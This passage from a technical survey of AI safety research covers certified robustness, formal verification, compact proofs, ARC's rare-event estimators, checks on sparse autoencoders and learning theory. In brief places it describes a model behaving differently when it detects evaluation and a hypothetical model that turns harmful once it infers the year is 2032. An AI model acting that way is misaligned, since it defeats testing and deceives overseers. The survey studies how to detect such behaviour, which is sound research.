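of x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

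The formula holds because moving x shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. In the worst case, f outputs "dog" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. If 90% of the cloud lies on the "dog" side, x is 1.28σ from the boundary, and "dog" keeps its majority until x has moved that far.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit on it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. It only needs to run f, so it works with any architecture. They applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet photographs. For 49% of the test images, the smoothed network gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

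This approach has drawbacks. The guarantee covers g, so a company would have to use g in its product, which means running the network many times for each answer. Noise also makes images harder to classify, even for networks trained on noisy ones. And the radius is smaller than it looks, because R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture change equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each to move by only a third of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

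Smoothing adds small amounts of noise to the input, but text does not change by small amounts. Some variants randomly substitute words instead, but their guarantees cover only substitutions of that kind. Smoothing also can show only that a model's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but nobody can yet do the same for "the model does not deceive the user". Requiring every sentence the model writes to be true would need a formula for truth, and it would not be enough, because true sentences can deceive. For example, a coding assistant that ran only one of forty tests and reports that "the test I ran passed" gives a false impression even though the sentence is true.

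A better definition of deception would mention what the user comes to believe and what the model represents as true. The user's beliefs are not in the network, and probes measure the model's representations imperfectly. A developer could train a second network to score replies for deception and try to prove that the score never exceeds a limit. But the proof would cover only the score, so any deception the scorer missed would count as safe.

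The competition's sentence classifiers have a simpler version of this problem. One of them must recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. Its creators took such questions, generated rewordings of each, and used an existing language model to turn every rewording into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the rewordings of each question. The property to verify is that the classifier labels every point in each box correctly. A proof doesn't cover a new rewording that falls outside the boxes, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. Verifiers found 662 counterexamples for the classifiers in this set, but the competition results don't show how many correspond to sentences a person could type.

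Another set concerns a controller that steers an aircraft on a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can write a formula for all realistic images of a taxiway, so the set includes a second network, called a generator, that produces the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. A verifier can then check how the controller responds over a range of positions and headings, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs apply to a real aircraft only if the generator's images match what the aircraft's camera would see.

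### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for advanced AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They start from the premise that tests cannot justify enough confidence in a system that could do catastrophic harm, because nobody can test every situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated supports this premise, since it made good test results poor evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The proposal needs three components, each based on a premise that critics dispute.

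*A world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The premise is that people, probably with help from AI, can build one that is accurate enough. Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world good enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty and need only cover what matters for the task. This answer works for a taxiing aircraft but is much less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people, because the model would have to predict how they react.

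*A safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. As with deception, the objection is that people cannot write down what they care about. The reply is that a specification need not contain everything people value and could instead rule out a limited list of harms, described in the world model's terms, such as a temperature or the concentration of a toxin. That makes the problem smaller, but it leaves out harms such as manipulation, for which nobody has a unit of measurement.

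A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The competition results are evidence against this being possible for a system that contains a large language model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the certificate may be a bound on a probability rather than an absolute proof, and that it does not have to be about the large model. The model could instead produce a plan, a small controller or a program, together with a proof that a simple checker can confirm.

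This last reply is the strongest part of the proposal, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one and doesn't require trust in whoever found it. It doesn't resolve the problems with the other two premises. If the world model omits a route to harm, the certificate will be valid but the system may still cause that harm.

### Proofs about software that a network wrote

AI systems can already write such proofs for ordinary software. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Earlier proofs were slow to write. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs covers test programs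 built from a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that no input up to a set size can make them crash with a memory error when they run as a single thread.

These theorems prove properties of the libraries, not of Claude. Suppose someone asks a language model for a function that never returns more than 0.5, and it writes min(x, 0.5). Anyone can prove the property from the code without looking at the model's weights. If the model wrote a function that returns 2 the next time, the checker would reject it because no valid proof would exist.

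A proof about the code can replace a proof about the network if the network affects the world only through code that has passed the check, and if the network cannot change the checker or the specification. The specification must also cover the harms that matter. For example, a proof that a library has no memory errors does not rule out that it sends a user's passwords to a stranger.

Verified code can also guard a network that stays in use. For example, a trillion-parameter model might set the rate of a drug pump, where any rate from 0 to 0.5 is safe. If the pump receives r(x) instead of the model's output x, the rate stays in that range whatever the model computes. A proof about two neurons then covers the whole system, because the property depends only on the final number. If the safe rate depends on the patient's weight and kidneys, the guard also needs that information and a correct rule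 for using it. If the model produces advice or a diagnosis, the guard would have to check whether the advice is good, and nobody has a specification for that.

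## Explanations judged by the bounds they give

Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to prove more about it with less work. If so, researchers can judge an explanation by the proof it makes possible rather than by how convincing it sounds.

The earlier network, r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never exceeds 0.5. A program given no explanation of the mechanism can look for an upper limit by cutting the range from −1 to 1 into equal pieces and using interval arithmetic on each. A piece of width w above 0.5 gives a limit of 0.5 + w, so proving a limit of 0.51 takes 200 pieces, and no number of pieces gives exactly 0.5. The explanation is that the second neuron turns on at 0.5 and cancels any further rise in the first. A program given this explanation can split the range at 0.5 and cancel the matching terms, which proves the exact limit in two cases.

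A wrong explanation makes the bound looser but not unsound. If somebody wrongly claims that the second neuron turns on at 0.7, the program splits there, and linear relaxation proves a bound of 0.62. That is tighter than the 0.75 it proves without a split, but looser than the 0.5 it proves with the right explanation.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and its position in the input hardly matters.

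The aim was to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, whereas most verifiers check a small region around one input. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives more than the true accuracy, for any model of this design. The second is a run of that calculation on one model, and the number of operations in the run is the proof's length. The calculation uses the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify.

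Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such strategies. These are the average results for five of them:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two numbers, with part of the model simplified and the leftover bounded crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

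The first strategy, running the model on every input, requires no understanding of how the model works. The second uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input 5, 20, 63, 12, it checks the largest number, 63, and the last, 12, first with 5 and then with 20. These separate checks are enough because a mixture of the two distractors, 5 and 20, can do no more harm than the worse of them. The third strategy also uses the finding that attention to a number depends on its size and hardly at all on the last token, so it can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case among them.

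The fourth strategy loses half of the bound because it finds the worst case for two parts of the model separately, and so may assume a different input for each. Interval arithmetic failed on r for the same reason.

More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. The shorter proofs can approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, in which only the size of a number matters. This approximation is closer for some of the 151 models than for others, and where it was closer, a proof of the same length tended to prove a higher accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation. The bound measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity, so the method supplies two of the criteria that researchers otherwise argue over. However, it only works for behaviour that somebody can specify, and Gross and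 colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Many small errors

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation always leaves something out, and what it leaves out looks like noise. Suppose there are 100 such errors, each shifting a score by 0.01 up or down at random. Their total is typically about 0.1, so an answer that leads by 0.5 is safe in practice. But a proof has to allow for all 100 errors shifting the score the same way, and it fails because their total would then be 1, which is more than the lead.

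Something similar happened in the experiments. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too loose for the proof to show anything. Multiplying out the tables avoids this but makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay well below the worst case when combined. If they are right, the problem will get worse in deep networks, and a better human explanation will not solve it. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of what happens in the worst case.

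### Estimates without guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, had already proposed arguments of this kind. A heuristic estimator calculates a best guess about a network's behaviour from its weights. It treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and then corrects the guess.

Suppose part of a network multiplies two numbers,

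u = 1 + x₁ and v = 2 + 0.5x₁ + x₂,

where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of u is 1 and the mean of v is 2, so if u and v were independent, the mean of their product would be 2. But the weights show that x₁ feeds into both. Their covariance is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the rule

mean of uv = (mean of u × mean of v) + covariance of u and v

gives 2.5, which is exactly right. Nobody had to run the network on a single input. In larger networks the corrections never end, because products of three or more quantities can have connections that no pair reveals. An estimator has to stop somewhere, and it offers no guarantee that what it left out is small.

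Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how many samples such reasoning could save. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately. The saving depends on independence. If two of the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

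ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, from which an estimator can do at least as well as sampling. In the time that sampling needs for 1/ε² runs, the estimator should achieve

(estimate − true mean)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output.

An explanation could meet this requirement by stating the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer a family of questions about the network, and measures its average error on questions drawn at random. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it deduces its answers from the network's structure. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, the estimator may not assume, as a sampler would, that the remaining inputs give the same output.

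The explanation is written for an algorithm, and the Alignment Research Center expects that people will not understand it. It could be faithful and predict well, but it would fail the test of brevity as badly as a list of weights does. Because the explanation need not be short, the conjecture is harder to refute with Lillicrap and Kording's argument that much of what a network learns cannot be compressed.

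### Rare outputs of small transformers

ARC wants such estimators mainly for events too rare to sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might never write documents convincing enough to trigger the harmful behaviour. But an estimator might detect that three neurons each respond to one clue, and that the model behaves harmfully if all three fire, without anyone finding a text that makes them fire.

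In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a much simpler version on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words, choosing each token independently. The task was to estimate the probability that a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about four billion runs per model and kind of input. They allowed each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

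Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token likely, then weight the results to correct for the search. If a one-in-a-million event happens in a tenth of the inputs chosen this way, each occurrence counts for about 1/100,000, so the average is one in a million. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely.

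Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. A fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop methods that don't search for inputs, because in some cases no search can succeed. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, finding an input that produces a chosen output would be infeasible, but treating the output as random would immediately give its probability.

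The ranking of the methods depended on how they were scored. Importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, for which Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) introduced a measure that accepts zeros and a method that reaches a rare event in stages, so that nine stages with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method keeps the activation vectors closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies.

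When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophes might prefer.

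None of this work yet estimates behaviour from a mechanism. The methods that avoid searching for inputs use only the activations just before the output, and Hilton hopes for successors that use the intermediate layers. The events were also single tokens, which a company could simply filter out.

### Random networks as a first case

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), published by ARC, presents an estimator for untrained networks with random weights. Given the weights of a particular network, the estimator approximates its average output. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that distribution. It describes the activations by their means, their covariances and, if the compute budget allows, higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution is from a bell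 curve.

For a fixed number of layers, and when the permitted error is small enough, the method provably needs about 1/n as many operations as sampling to reach the same average error, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof assumes random, independent weights and polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order terms. It was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, which sampling would almost always miss.

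These savings are in arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for real hardware, according to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The larger limitation is that the method works only on random networks, which have learned nothing. The activations of a wide random network are close to a bell curve, and training can create the kind of connections that the method ignores. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be an explanation that starts with the random network and is updated as the weights change at each step of training. ARC has an idea of what this might look like but no working method. It has also announced a contest to improve on its estimators, still for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC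 White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

Paul Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that the plan rests on two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. His evidence is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they found, although they may have spent their time on patterns that looked explicable. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, so that a process like training could find both. He thinks this is less than 50% likely, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

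### A formal critique of replacement networks

Gross and colleagues used explanations to help a prover. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September, use a prover to test explanations. Their targets are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which they call interpretable replacement networks because researchers read these networks' features in place of the model's own activations. They define such a network as δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations H if, for every h in H,

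every coordinate of h − SAE(h) lies between −δ and δ,

or, for a transcoder, every coordinate of MLP(h) − TC(h) does. They call it faithful if δ is "sufficiently small". To build H, they take a sentence, replace words with synonyms, record the activations at one layer for every version, and draw the smallest box around them.

Their main theorem is that their algorithm is sound, meaning that if it reports a δ for a box, the limit holds at every point in the box. Because an SAE has only one nonlinear layer, the algorithm can bound the effect of tens of thousands of dictionary items without tracking each one separately. This makes it fast, and a typical check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The largest SAE they checked, for Llama 3.2 1B, has 131,072 items. They describe the results as the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models.

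Existing SAEs and transcoders did poorly. In GPT-2, the proved limit for the SAE was below 1 at layer 1 but grew in later layers, as did the largest errors found by direct search. The researchers also searched each box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features most. For the worst layer of each model, the table shows the number of features that the old and new top-20 lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list.

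| Model | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A score of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remain on the list, and 0.05 means about two. Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request to "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment. Features about biology disappear from the list, so an auditor who relied on them might let the request through.

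An interpretability researcher could reject several of the assumptions behind these results, most importantly that every point in the box matters. In the earlier example with two neurons, a French recipe gives activations of (1.4, 0.2) and an English one gives (0.8, −0.6). Both have a cooking readout of 1, but the box around them also contains (0.8, 0.2), where the readout is 0.52, and there may be no recipe that produces that point. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so a box around a few sentences consists almost entirely of combinations that none of them produced. In the "culture" example, the paraphrase replaces "someone" with "somebody", but the biology features vanish at a point that the search found in the box, not in the reworded sentence itself.

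The critique also assumes that sentences with the same meaning should activate the same features. That is reasonable only if the model processes them in the same way, and it often doesn't. For example, replacing a single word changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. A faithful explanation of a fragile model should change when the model's computation changes. Ladner and Althoff accept this and say they would expect stable features only in a robust model.

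A third objection is that δ measures reconstruction rather than explanatory faithfulness, since a network that copied its input unchanged would have a δ of 0 and explain nothing. The measure also gives an error in a coordinate that later layers ignore the same weight as one that changes the answer. The critique doesn't apply to researchers who study a model's own neurons or weights, because they use no replacement network.

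Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's SAE at layer 6 to reduce its errors throughout the box. This cut the proved limit by about 90%, and the number of features active on an ordinary input fell from 74 to 14. But the typical limit was still about 50, and the prover could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. They have not yet verified a whole model, which would require showing that everything one layer can output lies inside the box assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes were about five times too small.

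Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running real paraphrases through the model, keeping only those that leave its predictions nearly unchanged, and comparing the features directly. If the lists of features still differed, the cause would be the SAEs rather than the model or the box.

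## How training produces representations

All the methods described so far start from a trained network. With a theory of learned representations, researchers could predict before training which features a network will form, in what order, and from what data. Barez and colleagues write that at present "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Networks with the same low loss can learn different features. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. A network that detects cows and one that detects grass could have the same loss, but only the first would recognise a cow on a beach. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem underspecification. The paper argues that it matters for safety because developers mostly shape a model's values by choosing its training data, without knowing which of the possible solutions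 the data will produce.

### Lazy and feature-learning networks

Very wide networks are easier to analyze mathematically. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 10,000 neurons with activations of around 1, and training has to change the output by 1. If each output weight is about 0.01 (one over the square root of the width), each activation only needs to change by 0.01 in the right direction, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If each output weight is only 0.0001 (one over the width), each activation has to change by 1.

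In the first case, the hidden representations end up almost where they started. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Because the weights barely move, the output is very nearly a linear function of them, and the gradients at the start of training are enough to describe the whole run. The neural tangent kernel collects these gradients:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w

The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the network's output for x. If K(x′, x′) is 1 and K(x, x′) is 0.5, a step that raises the output for x′ by 0.2 also raises the output for x by 0.1. In the lazy regime, K stays fixed during training. For squared error and small steps, a known formula then gives the trained network's output, and theorists can predict its average error on new data.

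The lazy regime makes the mathematics solvable but leaves out feature learning. Simon and colleagues note that definitions of feature learning vary, but all require the hidden activations for a given input to change during training. Lazy networks don't meet this requirement, and theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs. The lazy regime may still describe fine-tuning, which recent evidence suggests changes a language model almost linearly.

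In the second case, the representations have to change, so theorists call this the feature-learning or rich regime. Finite-width networks also show the difference. In a 2019 experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

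Most exact results for the feature-learning regime need simplified data or networks. For example, theorists assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that the right answer depends on only a few directions in them. They can then prove that a network finds those directions and needs fewer examples than any fixed-kernel method. Other results cover networks whose activation function squares its input, or simplified versions of attention, but no common framework connects all these results.

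### The maximal-update parametrization

Studying these two regimes produced a practical tool for setting hyperparameters, the numbers people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Suppose each step changes every weight by η in the most useful direction. The input to a neuron that adds up 256 activations of size 1 then changes by 256η, and the input to one that adds up 8,192 changes by 8,192η. A learning rate that suits the narrower network is therefore about 32 times too large for the wider one.

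The maximal-update parametrization, or µP, writes each hyperparameter as a constant times a power of the network's width, such as η = η₀ × widthᶜ for the learning rate. It sets the exponents so that features keep changing during training however wide the network is. "Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks" shows that every choice of exponents either makes training trivial or unstable, or leads to one of two regimes, the kernel regime or the feature-learning regime.

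Practitioners use µP to tune hyperparameters on small models and then reuse them on production-size ones. In one test with transformers, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under µP. The theory does not fully explain this success, because it concerns the limit of infinite width, and real networks are far from that limit.

*Quick paper review*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says the field has little practical benefit, with such scaling rules as the notable exception. It adds that people can also derive these rules from experiments or simple toy models, and that the engineers its author spoke to had not found academic theories of this kind useful for language models.

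### A linear network with two layers

The simplest network whose learning theorists can follow exactly has two layers and no nonlinear function. Its output is a linear function of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the weights of the two layers multiply each other.

Suppose that the data contain several independent patterns. In a table of living things and their properties, for example, the split between plants and animals affects many properties and is a strong pattern, while the split between robins and canaries affects few and is weak. Let s be the true strength of a pattern. The network passes the pattern through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second, so its learned strength is u = ab, and the pattern's contribution to the loss is ½(s − ab)². For very small steps, gradient descent gives

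da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u).

These equations keep a² − b² constant, so weights that start out equal, or "balanced", stay equal. Then a² and b² both equal u, and

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, it reaches half of s at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s.

With u₀ = 0.01, a pattern with s = 3 reaches half its final strength at t ≈ 0.95, and one with s = 1 does so at t ≈ 2.30.

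| Time | Strength learned, s = 3 | Strength learned, s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 4.42 |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 1.56 |
| 1.50 | 2.89 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.003 |

The network has nearly finished learning the strong pattern before it has learned a fifth of the weak one. If u starts at 0.0001 instead, the half-way times are 1.72 and 4.61, so the steps are further apart and the loss stays near 0.5 for a while between them.

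The order depends on the network having two layers. With a single weight, du/dt = s − u, and both patterns would reach half strength at about t = 0.69. The second layer makes the speed of learning a pattern proportional to how much of it the network has already learned, so strong patterns get further ahead as training continues.

This small theory predicts which patterns the network learns, in what order and when, from the data and the starting weights alone. It assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights already line up with the patterns. Real networks do not satisfy these assumptions, but many also learn simpler functions first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small language models that first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later structures such as induction heads and nested brackets. This order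 resembles the linear case, but nobody has calculated a strength s for nested brackets and used it to predict when a network will learn them.

### Grokking on modular addition

Researchers understand both the mechanism and the learning curve for one small nonlinear task, addition modulo 113. The count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. In 2023 Nanda and others trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the rest rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

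The trained network places the numbers around several circles, like the hours on a clock. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The later layers combine them for the two numbers, using identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Each possible answer c then gets the score

sum over the frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

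The right answer scores 1 on every circle. On a circle with frequency 1, the answer next to it scores 0.998, so that circle alone barely separates the two. Adding a circle with frequency 40, where the neighbouring answer scores −0.61, brings the totals to 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for the wrong one. The network that Nanda and others studied used five frequencies.

They checked this account by measuring the loss after removing either those frequencies or everything else from the network's output. Repeating these tests on snapshots from training explained the curve. The network first memorised the training pairs. The circuit then grew gradually over thousands of steps, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. The training rule included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This favoured the circuit, which fits the same data with smaller weights than memorising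 needs. Test accuracy jumped once training had removed most of the memorised answers.

Nanda and others worked this out after the network had grokked. Theorists have since built solvable models of modular arithmetic to explain why training finds such features. Modular addition is easier to study than language because it has an exact rule and mathematicians already knew that sines and cosines suit it.

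### Singular learning theory

Weight decay explains why training led to one solution rather than another in that network. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, offers a more general account of why training leads to some solutions rather than others. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking.

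The theory starts from the fact that many different weights can give the same loss. In the linear network, if s is 3, every pair of weights with ab = 3 is equally good, so the best solutions form a curve instead of a point. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a bowl with a single lowest point and two weights, λ is 1, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. For the valley along ab = 3, λ is ½, and the volume becomes only 10 times smaller. If the data fix all d weights of a network, λ is d/2. Each direction in which the weights can move freely lowers it by ½, so a low λ indicates a simple solution.

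Watanabe's central formula concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights after n examples. It favours the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the best point in the region. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. After 10,000 examples, the values are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the simple solution wins despite its higher loss. After 100,000 they are about 11,115 and 10,576, and the complex one wins. The switch comes at around 43,000 examples. If two solutions have the same loss, the formula always favours the one with the lower λ, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as deciding between algorithms that perform equally well.

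Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to explain a risk. If the simple solution only crudely imitates what developers intended and the complex one achieves it, training could settle on the simple one even though the complex one fits the data better.

But developers use gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights instead of comparing whole regions. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Hoogland calls Bayesian learning an idealised model of training and accepts that this leaves a gap. The plan is to derive predictions from the idealised model and check them on real networks, which requires measuring λ.

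### Measuring the learning coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by random sampling. They start from the trained weights w* and repeatedly take small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, while a restoring force of strength γ pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*),

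where β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. In a steep direction, the sampled weights settle at a height that adds about ½ to the estimate. In a flat direction they can wander without raising the loss, and it adds almost nothing.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this estimator throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped changing. In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow each other. In the second, it learned common longer sequences. The two parts of the induction circuit formed next, with previous-token heads in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Other training runs had similar stages. Because the estimate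 shows only when something changes, the researchers had to look for the heads separately. They also used the estimator at points that were not minima of the loss, where λ is not strictly defined.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor. They compared these estimates with how coarsely they could round a model's weights before its loss rose by 0.5. In theory, a higher λ means a smaller region of good weights, so the weights must be rounded more finely. The two quantities had a linear relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, but only over selected stretches of training. Both also rise during training, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper's main stated limitations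 are that the estimates are sensitive to sampler settings and probably differ from the true values.

Other work also casts doubt on sampled estimates of the learning coefficient λ. Mathematicians know the exact coefficient for some models, including deep linear networks, but not for any large transformer. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), the sampler is not guaranteed to converge. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed three sets of sampler settings for four experiments. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings tuned on one small network gave an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 on that network but 157 ± 57 on another. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true λ. Settings that keep the samples closer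 to w* reduce the bias, but they also make the sampler move less and the results noisier.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made the most direct comparison with a known mechanism, the one Pythia-1B uses to choose closing brackets, as in "( [ ] )". They first used interventions to identify the circuit, which consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. In one intervention, removing the directions that store which brackets are open lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had little effect.

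They found that the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer measuring the region around the trained model. When they prevented this by strengthening the force that pulls the weights back toward their trained values, the result reflected only that force. They then accepted only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged. With this method, the components with high estimates in the final model tended to be those whose removal did the most damage (rank correlation 0.64). On natural text with brackets, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

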